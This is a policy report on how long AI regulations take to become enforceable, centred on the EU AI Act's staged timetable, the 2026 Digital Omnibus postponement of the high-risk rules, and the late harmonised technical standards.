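# How long AI rules take to become enforceable, and how that compares with the pace of AI progress

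## Stages from adoption to enforcement, and how delay is measured

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, agency rules and executive orders. The European Union, China, South Korea and several American states have adopted binding rules on AI in the 2020s. The broadest is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses and sets requirements for others according to their risk.

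An AI rule rarely binds anyone on the day its text becomes final. Firms usually get months or years to prepare, regulators have to hire staff and write guidance, and legislatures sometimes change the effective date before it arrives. Developers release more capable systems in the meantime, so a rule written for one generation of AI may first bind the developers of a later one. The measured delay depends on which dates one chooses as its start and end.

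### One duty and its dates

Take an imaginary law that obliges the makers of AI hiring tools to test them for bias.

| Stage | Date | Months from adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1 March 2021 | −24 |
| Adoption | 1 March 2023 | 0 |
| Entry into force | 1 April 2023 | 1 |
| Application date in the original text | 1 March 2025 | 24 |
| Application date after a postponement | 1 December 2025 | 33 |
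| Power to penalise | 1 June 2026 | 39 |
| First penalty | 1 September 2027 | 54 |

Adoption is the date on which the text becomes final, through signature, promulgation (the state's formal proclamation of a law) or, for an agency rule, final publication. The text becomes law when it enters into force, but the duty to test binds the makers of hiring tools only from its application date, which may be years later. The duty becomes enforceable once it applies and an authority or court has the power to back it with a penalty or an order.

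Three intervals separate adoption from that point. The scheduled delay runs from adoption to the application date in the original text, here 24 months. Slippage is the time by which the real application date falls after the one first scheduled, here 9 months. The enforcement gap runs from the real application date to the date on which an authority can penalise a breach, here 6 months. Together they make up the total delay:

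total delay = scheduled delay + slippage + enforcement gap = 24 + 9 + 6 = 39 months

The components of the delay matter as well as the total. If the legislature had kept the original application date and the regulator's powers had still arrived on 1 June 2026, slippage would be zero, the enforcement gap would be 15 months and the total would still be 39 months. But for nine of those months, a firm that skipped the test would have been breaking the law, whereas after a postponement it would not. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows an enforcement gap in practice, with duties for makers of general-purpose AI models beginning a year before enforcement does.

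The measured delay does not include the time until the first penalty. That time depends on whether anyone breaks the rule, how long an investigation takes and what else the regulator has to do, and a law that everybody obeys never leads to a penalty. Some duties also have two application dates, because legislators often exempt systems already on the market, temporarily or permanently, a practice lawyers call grandfathering. For example, the EU gave the makers of certain content-generating systems already on sale four extra months to meet one transparency duty.

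### Where the clock starts

This report measures delay from adoption and treats time from proposal as a separate figure. The adoption date is public and exact, and the bargaining is over by then. The time between proposal and adoption shows how long politicians take to agree, and many proposals are never adopted.

Choosing a different starting point can more than double the measured delay. The AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 came 24 months after the Act entered into force and nearly 26 months after it was signed, but 63 months after the Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, use the proposal date to show how far AI advanced during the negotiations.

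*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) measures delay from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It counts about 610 days, or 1.67 years, to the EU AI Act's entry into force, then two years of rollout. Kim models the spread of regulation as an S-shaped curve that climbs from 10% to 90% coverage during the rollout. The curve reaches its midpoint halfway through the rollout, so shortening the initial lag by a year brings the midpoint forward by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year brings it forward by only six months. In the simulation, starting the rollout a year earlier reduces the accumulated gap between technology and regulation by 64.2%, and halving the rollout reduces it by 30.3%.

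Kim offers these percentages as illustrations of structure, not predictions, and the two-to-one advantage of an early start follows largely from the shape of the assumed curve. The choice of starting point also affects the conclusion. The Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so a lag counted from ChatGPT's launch is a poor measure of how late European lawmakers began.

### Why lawmakers delay on purpose

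Much of the delay is deliberate. Firms need time to test a product, document it and train people to supervise it, so a duty that applied immediately would put even careful firms in breach. Regulators need time too. EU lawmakers explained their reasons in *Recital 179*, part of the AI Act's preamble. They wanted the supervising authorities and the system for certifying products to be working before the main rules applied, so they made the provisions on those bodies apply one year earlier. They also wanted codes of practice, voluntary documents that set out one way to meet certain duties, to be ready three months before the duties for general-purpose models began, so that companies could show compliance on time.

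The outright bans took effect first, six months after entry into force and well before any regulator could impose a fine. Lawmakers chose the early date because they judged the risks unacceptable and expected the bans to affect other proceedings, such as civil cases, in the meantime.

Legislators also leave detail to later documents. A statute may require accuracy or human oversight in a single sentence and rely on a standards body to specify what engineers must do. Until the standard is published, firms know they will have a duty but not how to meet it, and pressure grows to postpone the date when the duty applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, blames the late arrival of standards and national authorities for a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected.

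*Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, by Fagan and Khan, models the choice of when a law should take effect. In the model, a crisis arrives at a random time, and the law reduces the harm if it is already in effect. Making the law has a fixed cost. Waiting defers that cost and brings information, which is useful because a sea wall built too soon, for example, may be in the wrong place or unnecessary. But waiting also raises the chance that the crisis comes before the law takes effect. Fagan and Khan then add citizens, who hear the announced date and decide how much to prepare. Citizens invest less when the date is later, so the best date is earlier than it would be if their preparation did not depend on it.

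Their model assumes that lawmakers and citizens want the same outcome. That assumption fits a flood defence better than a duty that costs a company money, because a company that expects a postponement has reason to put off preparing even when the deadline is near. Postponing a safety duty also saves money for the firms it covers, while the people it was meant to protect go without it for longer. Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it determines who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, and when.

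### Unfinished and never-ending delays

The average delay between adoption and application comes out too short if it is calculated only from rules that already apply, because slow rules are the most likely to be missing. Such an average leaves out rules that do not apply yet, for which the time since adoption is only a minimum. It also leaves out rules that never apply because a legislature repeals them, an agency withdraws them or a court blocks them first.

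Suppose a country has adopted five AI rules. Three came to apply after 12, 18 and 24 months, an average of 18. The fourth, adopted 30 months ago, is still pending, and the legislature repealed the fifth before it took effect. If the fourth rule applied tomorrow, the average of four would be 21 months, and it would rise with each further month of waiting. The fifth can't be included in the average because it never took effect. A median works better because it can include all five rules. In the order 12, 18, 24, at least 30 and never, the middle value is 24 months, whatever happens to the fourth rule. With so few rules, even a median leaves out a lot of information, so it is safer to list the delays and mark each unfinished one "so far".

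A rule's delay cannot be fully measured if the rule does not yet apply or is withdrawn before it does. The EU's rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products now have an application date in August 2028, so their delay is still a forecast. In the United States, new administrations often freeze their predecessors' unfinished regulations. A White House memorandum of 20 January 2017 told agencies to postpone the effective dates of recently published rules by 60 days. TRG (2017), an American consultancy, reviewed earlier freezes and found that numerous agencies had delayed final rules and then withdrawn or changed them, so a temporary postponement can become permanent.

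### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology law call the wider difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a condition in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The standard work is a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's own chapter contrasts exponential growth in fields such as computing and DNA sequencing with legislatures, agencies and courts that, on his evidence, had become slower in recent decades. In one of his examples, from American clean-air law, Congress tied compliance requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required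 the environmental regulator to update that standard periodically. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, attribute the problem to developers who know more than their regulators and pay better salaries, and to lobbies that defend the status quo. The AI Act nearly became another example. Reuel and Undheim recount that foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) rose to prominence midway through the negotiations and did not fit the original risk categories. Lawmakers could add a clause only because the text was not yet final.

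The Collingridge dilemma explains why starting earlier does not fully solve the problem of delay. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", according to a passage from the book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then firms, customers and infrastructure depend on the technology, which Collingridge called entrenchment. He advised keeping options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes society can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Technologies with large unit size, heavy capital costs and long lead times do worse on that test. Critics have objected that the dilemma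 separates early from late too sharply, because engineers and society shape a technology together throughout its development. A legislature that waits for proof of harm still faces the total delay afterwards, while one that moves early to allow for the delay must write its rule with less knowledge.

### Lead time

A planner who wants to act on a warning sign, such as an AI system passing a test of dangerous skill, needs to know the lead time, meaning how long before the harm the work must begin. If the imaginary hiring law is typical, a government without a draft needs 24 months from proposal to adoption and 39 more before it can penalise anyone, or 63 in all. If the warning comes three years before the harm, penalties become possible 27 months after the harm. Even if the government adopted a finished text on the day of the warning, it would be three months late. Kim assumes that the computing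 power used to train AI doubles every six months, which would make it grow about ninetyfold over the 39 months between adoption and penalties.

Rules that depend on new equipment take even longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor or restrict AI chips, cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop controls built into the chips, and another 4 years for them to spread widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, and a legislature can do little to shorten it by voting sooner after a warning.

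Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, defines governance lag for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that perceive and act in the physical world. The lag is the delay, and the mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in the use of such machines and an institutional response able to deal with its consequences. It ends only with a "substantive" response, one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

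Liu's lag starts earlier than total delay and can also end earlier. It starts with events in the world, before legislators begin drafting, and can end when a regulator opens a formal review, before any firm has a new duty. When the response is a new statute, though, the two measures can end together, because Liu's lag continues after adoption if adoption alone doesn't change any enforceable obligation.

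One way to shorten the lead time is to adopt a rule in advance that takes effect when a set threshold is crossed. Liu gives an example for warehouses, where a review would begin once robots' operating hours had risen by more than 20% within a year while human hours in the same tasks had fallen by more than 10%. The figures are illustrative, and Liu has not tested them against data.

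## The EU's high-risk rules and the 2026 postponement

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores loan applicants. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Under the 2024 text, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

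### The full timetable

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then negotiated the text, and their presidents signed it on 13 June 2024. It appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties take effect in stages. The table combines dates from *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the Parliament's research service (EPRS) last updated in October 2026, and a summary by the law firm Cooley (2026).

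| Rules | Original application date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions, staff training in AI, eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Certification bodies, general-purpose models, governance, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except 2 December 2026 for content marking by systems already on the market |
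| High-risk systems in listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| At least one supervised test scheme ("sandbox") in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child-abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

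The chapter on penalties began to apply six months after the first bans, and EPRS dates the general start of enforcement to August 2026. Both dates fall before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, so the law allows those rules to be enforced from their first day. Any member state that still lacks a regulator by then won't be able to enforce them in practice.

### Listed uses and regulated products

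A system can count as high-risk because of what people use it for or because of the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists the uses. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the eight areas they fall into: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A system in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must document its judgment that the system is exempt and register the system in an EU database.

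Annex I lists existing EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements before sale). Independent organisations called notified bodies carry out these checks. If a product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards for its assessment, the manufacturer can still do so.

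The amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), also changed which products fall under the rules. Under the new definition, software that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A program that shortens waiting times for a lift would probably not count as one, but a program that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would. The amendment also took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

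### Late guidance and missing authorities

Support for a delay grew during the summer of 2025, while Commission officials were still promising to keep to the timetable, a position they later reversed. In *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, Andrews reports strong calls for a delay from American and EU businesses, which argued that the Act burdened them and left too little time to prepare. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

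The complaint had a basis, because the two European standards organisations had missed their deadlines for the technical standards. The Commission then missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining how to tell whether a system is high-risk. It published a draft on 19 May. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, with the final version planned for the end of 2026. If the original date had stood, the consultation would have closed ten days before the rules applied, and the final guidance would have come months later. A company with a borderline product would have had to classify it without that guidance and risk a fine for getting it wrong.

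Member states were late too. Each must name the authorities that supervise AI systems and approve notified bodies, and the Act's governance chapter had applied since August 2025. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported that in early 2026 several states had still not designated their enforcement bodies.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, considers this the more important cause. Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, whereas the Act cannot work without national enforcement. Caroli thinks most of the public debate blamed the standards alone.

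That is legally correct, but it explains the delay better for some systems than for others. A manufacturer whose medical device needs outside certification cannot sell it if no notified body is qualified to assess it. Among the listed uses, however, the legislators' preamble to the Omnibus mentions only biometric systems as currently needing notified bodies. Makers of hiring or credit software assess their own systems. If their country has no regulator, nobody can punish them for a breach, but they can still comply. Legislators could have kept the original date for them and accepted an enforcement gap, as they did with the first bans. These companies did lack standards and guidance on classification, and they received the longer of the two postponements.

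### The Commission's conditional dates

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. It did not simply name a later date. The high-risk rules would apply a set time after the Commission had formally decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, in the words of the draft reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025). Those measures could be harmonised standards or other support tools. Companies would get six months' notice for listed uses and twelve for regulated products. If the Commission made no decision, the rules would apply anyway on a final date, which lawyers call a backstop. Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* gives the two backstops as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The proposal thus came down to two formulas:

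listed uses: the earlier of (decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

regulated products: the earlier of (decision + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

Andrews reports that the standards organisations were aiming for the end of 2026. If they had met that target and the Commission had made its decision on 31 December, the rules would have applied to listed uses at the end of June 2027, about five months before the backstop, and to regulated products at the end of December 2027, about seven months before theirs. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for listed uses, and one after 2 August 2027 would not have changed the date for either group.

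The scheme addressed the stated problem directly, because the duties would start once companies had the means to meet them. Caroli argued that it also gave companies that wanted more time an incentive to slow the standards down. Companies have some influence over the pace because their experts sit on the committees that write the standards. The backstop limited how much a company could gain by stalling, but it did not remove the incentive. William Fry advised clients to keep preparing for August 2026, since nobody knew when the Commission would decide or whether the Omnibus would pass.

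### From proposal to law in eight months

The Commission could have proposed only new dates by amending the single article that contains them, which Caroli thought might have passed in as little as a couple of months. Instead, it put the dates in a wider package, so a dispute about any other part could delay them. As a warning, Caroli cited a similar package on sustainability rules, for which the Parliament had needed almost nine months just to settle its negotiating position. At that pace, the original high-risk rules would have applied in August 2026 and then stopped applying when the amendment passed.

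This package moved faster. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 (EPRS, 2026), and the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators expected a deal in late April but missed that target because they disagreed about the product laws in Annex I (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

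Industry groups had argued that products with their own safety laws should not face a second set of rules. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, warned that moving AI rules into those laws could delay standards in each sector. Caroli gave the example of a doll with a chatbot that tells a child to do something harmful. In an interview with Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Caroli argued that if toys were exempt from the AI Act, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until legislators had updated the toy safety law. The compromise moved only machinery out of the AI Act. For the other products, including toys and medical devices, the Commission may lift particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection.

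The negotiators reached their deal in the early hours of 7 May, and two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4 with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June with less support than in March: 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

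The official record, the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), shows that the Council adopted the Omnibus on 29 June 2026. EPRS dates the adoption to 29 May, which cannot be right because the Parliament had not yet held its final vote. The two presidents signed the act on 8 July, which is the adoption date if adoption means signature, the measure applied to the AI Act itself. The Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July. New EU laws usually enter into force twenty days after publication, but the legislators cited urgency and set the date for the third day, 27 July.

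From proposal to signature, the Omnibus took less than eight months. The AI Act itself had taken almost 38.

### Why legislators chose fixed dates

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported in March that the Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty. The Council agreed. Its statement on the final vote, which the EU's diplomatic service republished as *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS, 2026), describes the dates as the negotiators' top priority in the package.

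Fixed dates make it easier for companies to prepare. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, lists the tasks: audit existing systems, build a process for managing risk, write the technical documentation and, where necessary, undergo a conformity assessment. The firm warned in May 2026 that even the eighteen months then remaining were less generous than they sounded. An early start would have given companies only six months' notice. Fixed dates also prevent a company from postponing its duties just by slowing down the standards, unless legislators amend the Act again.

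Legislators fixed the dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the same as the Commission's backstops. They gave up the possibility of an earlier start in exchange for certainty. The rules will apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. In the preamble, legislators wrote only that the Commission should have guidance and other support in place "in due time". Some of that support will come late even if everyone keeps to schedule. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the AI Act fits with the product laws, and its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to listed uses.

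### The delay in months

The figures below run from signature on 13 June 2024, rounded to whole months.

| | Listed uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled delay | 26 | 38 |
| Slippage | 16 | 12 |
| Enforcement gap on paper | 0 | 0 |
| Total delay | 42 | 50 |
| Time from proposal to application | 79 | 87 |

The postponement lengthened the delay by about three-fifths for listed uses and about a third for regulated products. It also shortened the gap between the two application dates from twelve months to eight. If the new dates hold, the rules will apply to hiring software more than six and a half years after they were proposed, and to medical devices more than seven years after. A further amendment could lengthen both periods.

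### Systems already on the market

The postponement may exempt some systems permanently. Since 2024, the AI Act has exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, so postponing the rules enlarged the exempt group. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers these systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant application date. According to the preamble, the exemption applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the date, it can go on selling identical units later without new certification.

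Suppose a company first sells a CV-screening program in November 2027. It can sell the same program to new customers in 2029 or 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches an equivalent program in January 2028 has to meet all of them. If the original date had been kept, both would have had to comply.

The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. Cooley's table lists this date as an extended deadline, but it was already in the 2024 Act. Soares gives the date as 31 December 2030, which does not match the amended article.

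Critics objected to the exemption more than to the delay. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the Parliament, called it a loophole in an interview with Soares and said it rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early, because those systems carry the most duties. Caroli said that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that a large share of the high-risk systems launched before then would never have to comply.

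How many systems stay exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products constantly, and a vendor that replaces the model inside a hiring tool may well lose the exemption. If regulators read the term strictly, most commercial software would come under the Act within a few years. A lenient reading would leave it outside and give vendors a reason to keep an old design when a better one is available. None of the critics estimates how many systems are involved, and nobody can yet observe whether companies are hurrying products to market, because the cut-off is still a year away.

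### A ban that applied within five months

The same regulation contains a new prohibition with a much shorter delay. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The latter include "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban took 147 days from signature to application, or just under five months, compared with 42 and 50 months for the high-risk rules.

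The Commission had not proposed the ban. The Parliament initiated it, according to a July briefing by Lewis Silkin (2026), and by early April both the Parliament and the Council supported a ban but disagreed about when it should start. McNamara told Soares that it could apply almost immediately after publication, perhaps in July. The Council preferred a date around February 2027, which Caroli said would allow almost another year of harm. The December date fell between the two. The ban has no exemption for systems already on the market.

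The maker of an app whose purpose is to produce such images has to withdraw it. The ban is harder to apply to general image generators, whose makers break the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The legislators listed possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output, but they set no numerical threshold. Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, whom Soares cites, had complained that the drafts were similarly vague and that consent is difficult to verify.

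Legislators applied this duty quickly, even without a precise standard, because they judged the harm severe and already widespread. The ban also covers a narrow kind of output, while the high-risk rules require a system of documentation and testing across eight areas of use and many kinds of product. Companies therefore have more to prepare for the high-risk rules, which explains part of the difference in delay. Political urgency explains much of the rest, as it did with the Act's first bans.

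### Was the postponement justified?

Defenders of the postponement argued mainly that it would provide legal certainty. Andrews reports that Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the standards were not ready and that the Omnibus would give the Commission time to complete the system. McNamara said that the law extended deadlines while preserving the structure of the Act. Arba Kokalari, the other lead negotiator, also cited competitiveness and told entrepreneurs "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

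The argument from certainty holds for August 2026. By that date the Commission had not finished its guidance on classification, and the standards organisations had not published any of the standards for high-risk systems. Companies that built their compliance work on guesses might have had to redo it, which large companies could probably have afforded more easily than small ones. The argument from competitiveness is weaker, because neither negotiator said how much investment or growth the extra months would bring.

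Opponents doubted that uncertainty was the real motive. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. According to the two groups, organisers of one Commission event used electronic polls to ask a room of industry representatives which provisions were unnecessarily burdensome. These figures measure access to officials. They don't establish whether the Commission would have proposed a different law without that access, and the standards were late in any case. The postponement means that for 16 more months, people rejected by an algorithm for a job or a loan have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

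The final law did not satisfy industry either. In July, companies complained that the EU's wider deregulation programme was too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects from another direction. Raposo thinks that the AI Act asks too much of companies, and might have been expected to welcome relief. But in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) Raposo argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", because the Act's main faults lie in its design. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as health care, policing and education, and one that is useful in a hospital may mean almost nothing in a school. Notified bodies able to assess a product under several EU laws at once are scarce. A company that could not comply because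 a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline comes. (Raposo gives the postponement for listed uses as seventeen months, but the dates are sixteen apart.)

"Only" is a slight overstatement, because the Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, removed the double regulation of machinery and let certification bodies apply once for approval under several laws. Raposo acknowledges the single application but doubts that it will help without more qualified bodies. The preamble provides for bodies already approved under product laws to assess AI systems for 18 months, under certain conditions, which could ease the shortage. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for regulated products apply.

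Events so far mostly support Raposo on the standards. EPRS reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. That left about fourteen months before the rules apply to listed uses. If the standards organisations finish in the first half of 2027, companies will have at least five months to apply the standards, and the postponement will have achieved its main purpose. If they do not, legislators will again have to choose between applying the rules without standards and amending the Act.

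On the day of the proposal, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, repeated the common remark that AI moves too quickly for regulators. Caroli then asked how, if that was true, anyone could know that the same framework would still be relevant two years later. The Omnibus partly addresses general design faults, since the Commission can amend some technical lists without a new law, but changing the dates requires another vote of the Parliament and the Council.

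## The late European technical standards

Legislators gave the late technical standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Companies need the standards because the AI Act alone does not specify how to comply. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure or method of measurement. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants could check its rankings against those of experienced recruiters or against the later performance of the people hired, and the two checks might give different results.

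### What a harmonised standard does

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only general goals, called essential requirements, and left the technical detail to European standards organisations. For AI, these are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical engineering, CENELEC. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.

A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the Official Journal. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the Commission's guide to the AI standards, this "presumption of conformity" moves the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose a regulator thinks a hiring program keeps inadequate logs. If the maker has followed a harmonised standard on logging, the regulator must prove that the logs fall short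 of the Act. Otherwise, the maker must show that they are adequate. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so the maker would still have to show by other means that its training data is sound.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in April 2025 that the standards, though voluntary, would make compliance much easier (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). Experience with other products suggests that going without them can be expensive. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist who tracks the AI standards, gives the example of the EU's radio equipment law. Until 2025, some of its cybersecurity duties had no harmonised standard, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for a costly outside assessment instead of assessing their own products.

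### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process with a formal request that lists the standards it wants and the articles of the law they must cover. CEN and CENELEC may refuse the request. If they accept, a technical committee writes the drafts. For AI, this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend as observers to point out where a draft departs from the law.

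A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then to a formal vote of the national members. After publication, the Commission assesses the standard against a checklist, which includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests, among other things. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins.

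Only one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed all these steps. Its history gives an idea of how long each step takes. The table combines the date of the Commission's request with enquiry dates from Lumenova AI (2025), a software company, and later dates from Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation.

| Steps | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Request, acceptance and drafting | 22 May 2023 to 30 October 2025 | 29 months |
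| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Revision, formal vote and adoption | 22 January to 12 July 2026 | Under 6 months |
| Publication, Commission assessment and citation | 12 July to 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

The whole process took almost 41 months, most of it spent on drafting. CEN and CENELEC can skip only the formal vote, and only if the enquiry has a positive result. Companies may use a standard as soon as it is published, but it has no special legal status until the Commission cites it. According to Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, citation typically comes months or even years after publication, so a three-month wait was short.

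The October date that EPRS gives for this standard is the date of its citation. CEN and CENELEC had already announced its publication on 30 July, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard helps companies meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have procedures for governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. It covers how a company organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that the company's product is accurate, secure or free of bias.

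### Two missed deadlines

The Commission's request of May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, until April 2025, to draft and adopt the standards. In September 2024, the two organisations reported significant delays. The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025, two months after the deadline.

Sources give different dates for the new deadline. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the secretariat of JTC 21 to national officials, puts it at August 2026. The request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), sets it at 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the document. CEN and CENELEC had two months to update their work plan, so the plan could have arrived about a week before the finished standards were due.

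The drafters had already said publicly that they would miss this deadline when the Commission wrote it into law. Kroet reported in April 2025 that CEN and CENELEC had postponed the standards from August 2025 to 2026. The first missed deadline is therefore better evidence of how far the work had fallen behind.

### The remaining standards

The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but none for general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, published on 10 July 2026 by Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, gives the status of seven draft standards besides EN 18286.

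| Draft standard | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | Enquiry finished, drafters processing comments before a new vote |
| Taxonomy | Enquiry open until 16 July |
| Cybersecurity | Enquiry open until 30 July |
| Risk management | Enquiry open until 30 July |
| Logging | Enquiry open until 20 August |
| Bias | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |

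All of the standards were still in development in October, according to EPRS. EN 18286 took 265 days to go from the end of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the standards on risk management and cybersecurity in April 2027 and the one on logging in May, about seven months before the rules for listed uses apply on 2 December 2027. If the enquiries for the standards on bias and data opened in September 2026 and lasted twelve weeks, the Commission would cite those standards between mid-August and mid-September 2027. Makers of hiring and credit software, for whom bias is a central concern, would then have eleven to fifteen weeks to apply the final text before 2 December.

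Skipping the formal vote would shorten these times, and a longer assessment by the Commission would lengthen them. Companies can prepare from the published drafts, but they may have to redo some of the work. At this pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the standards on bias and data after the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would probably have to extend the request, as it did in 2025.

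### Why the drafting took so long

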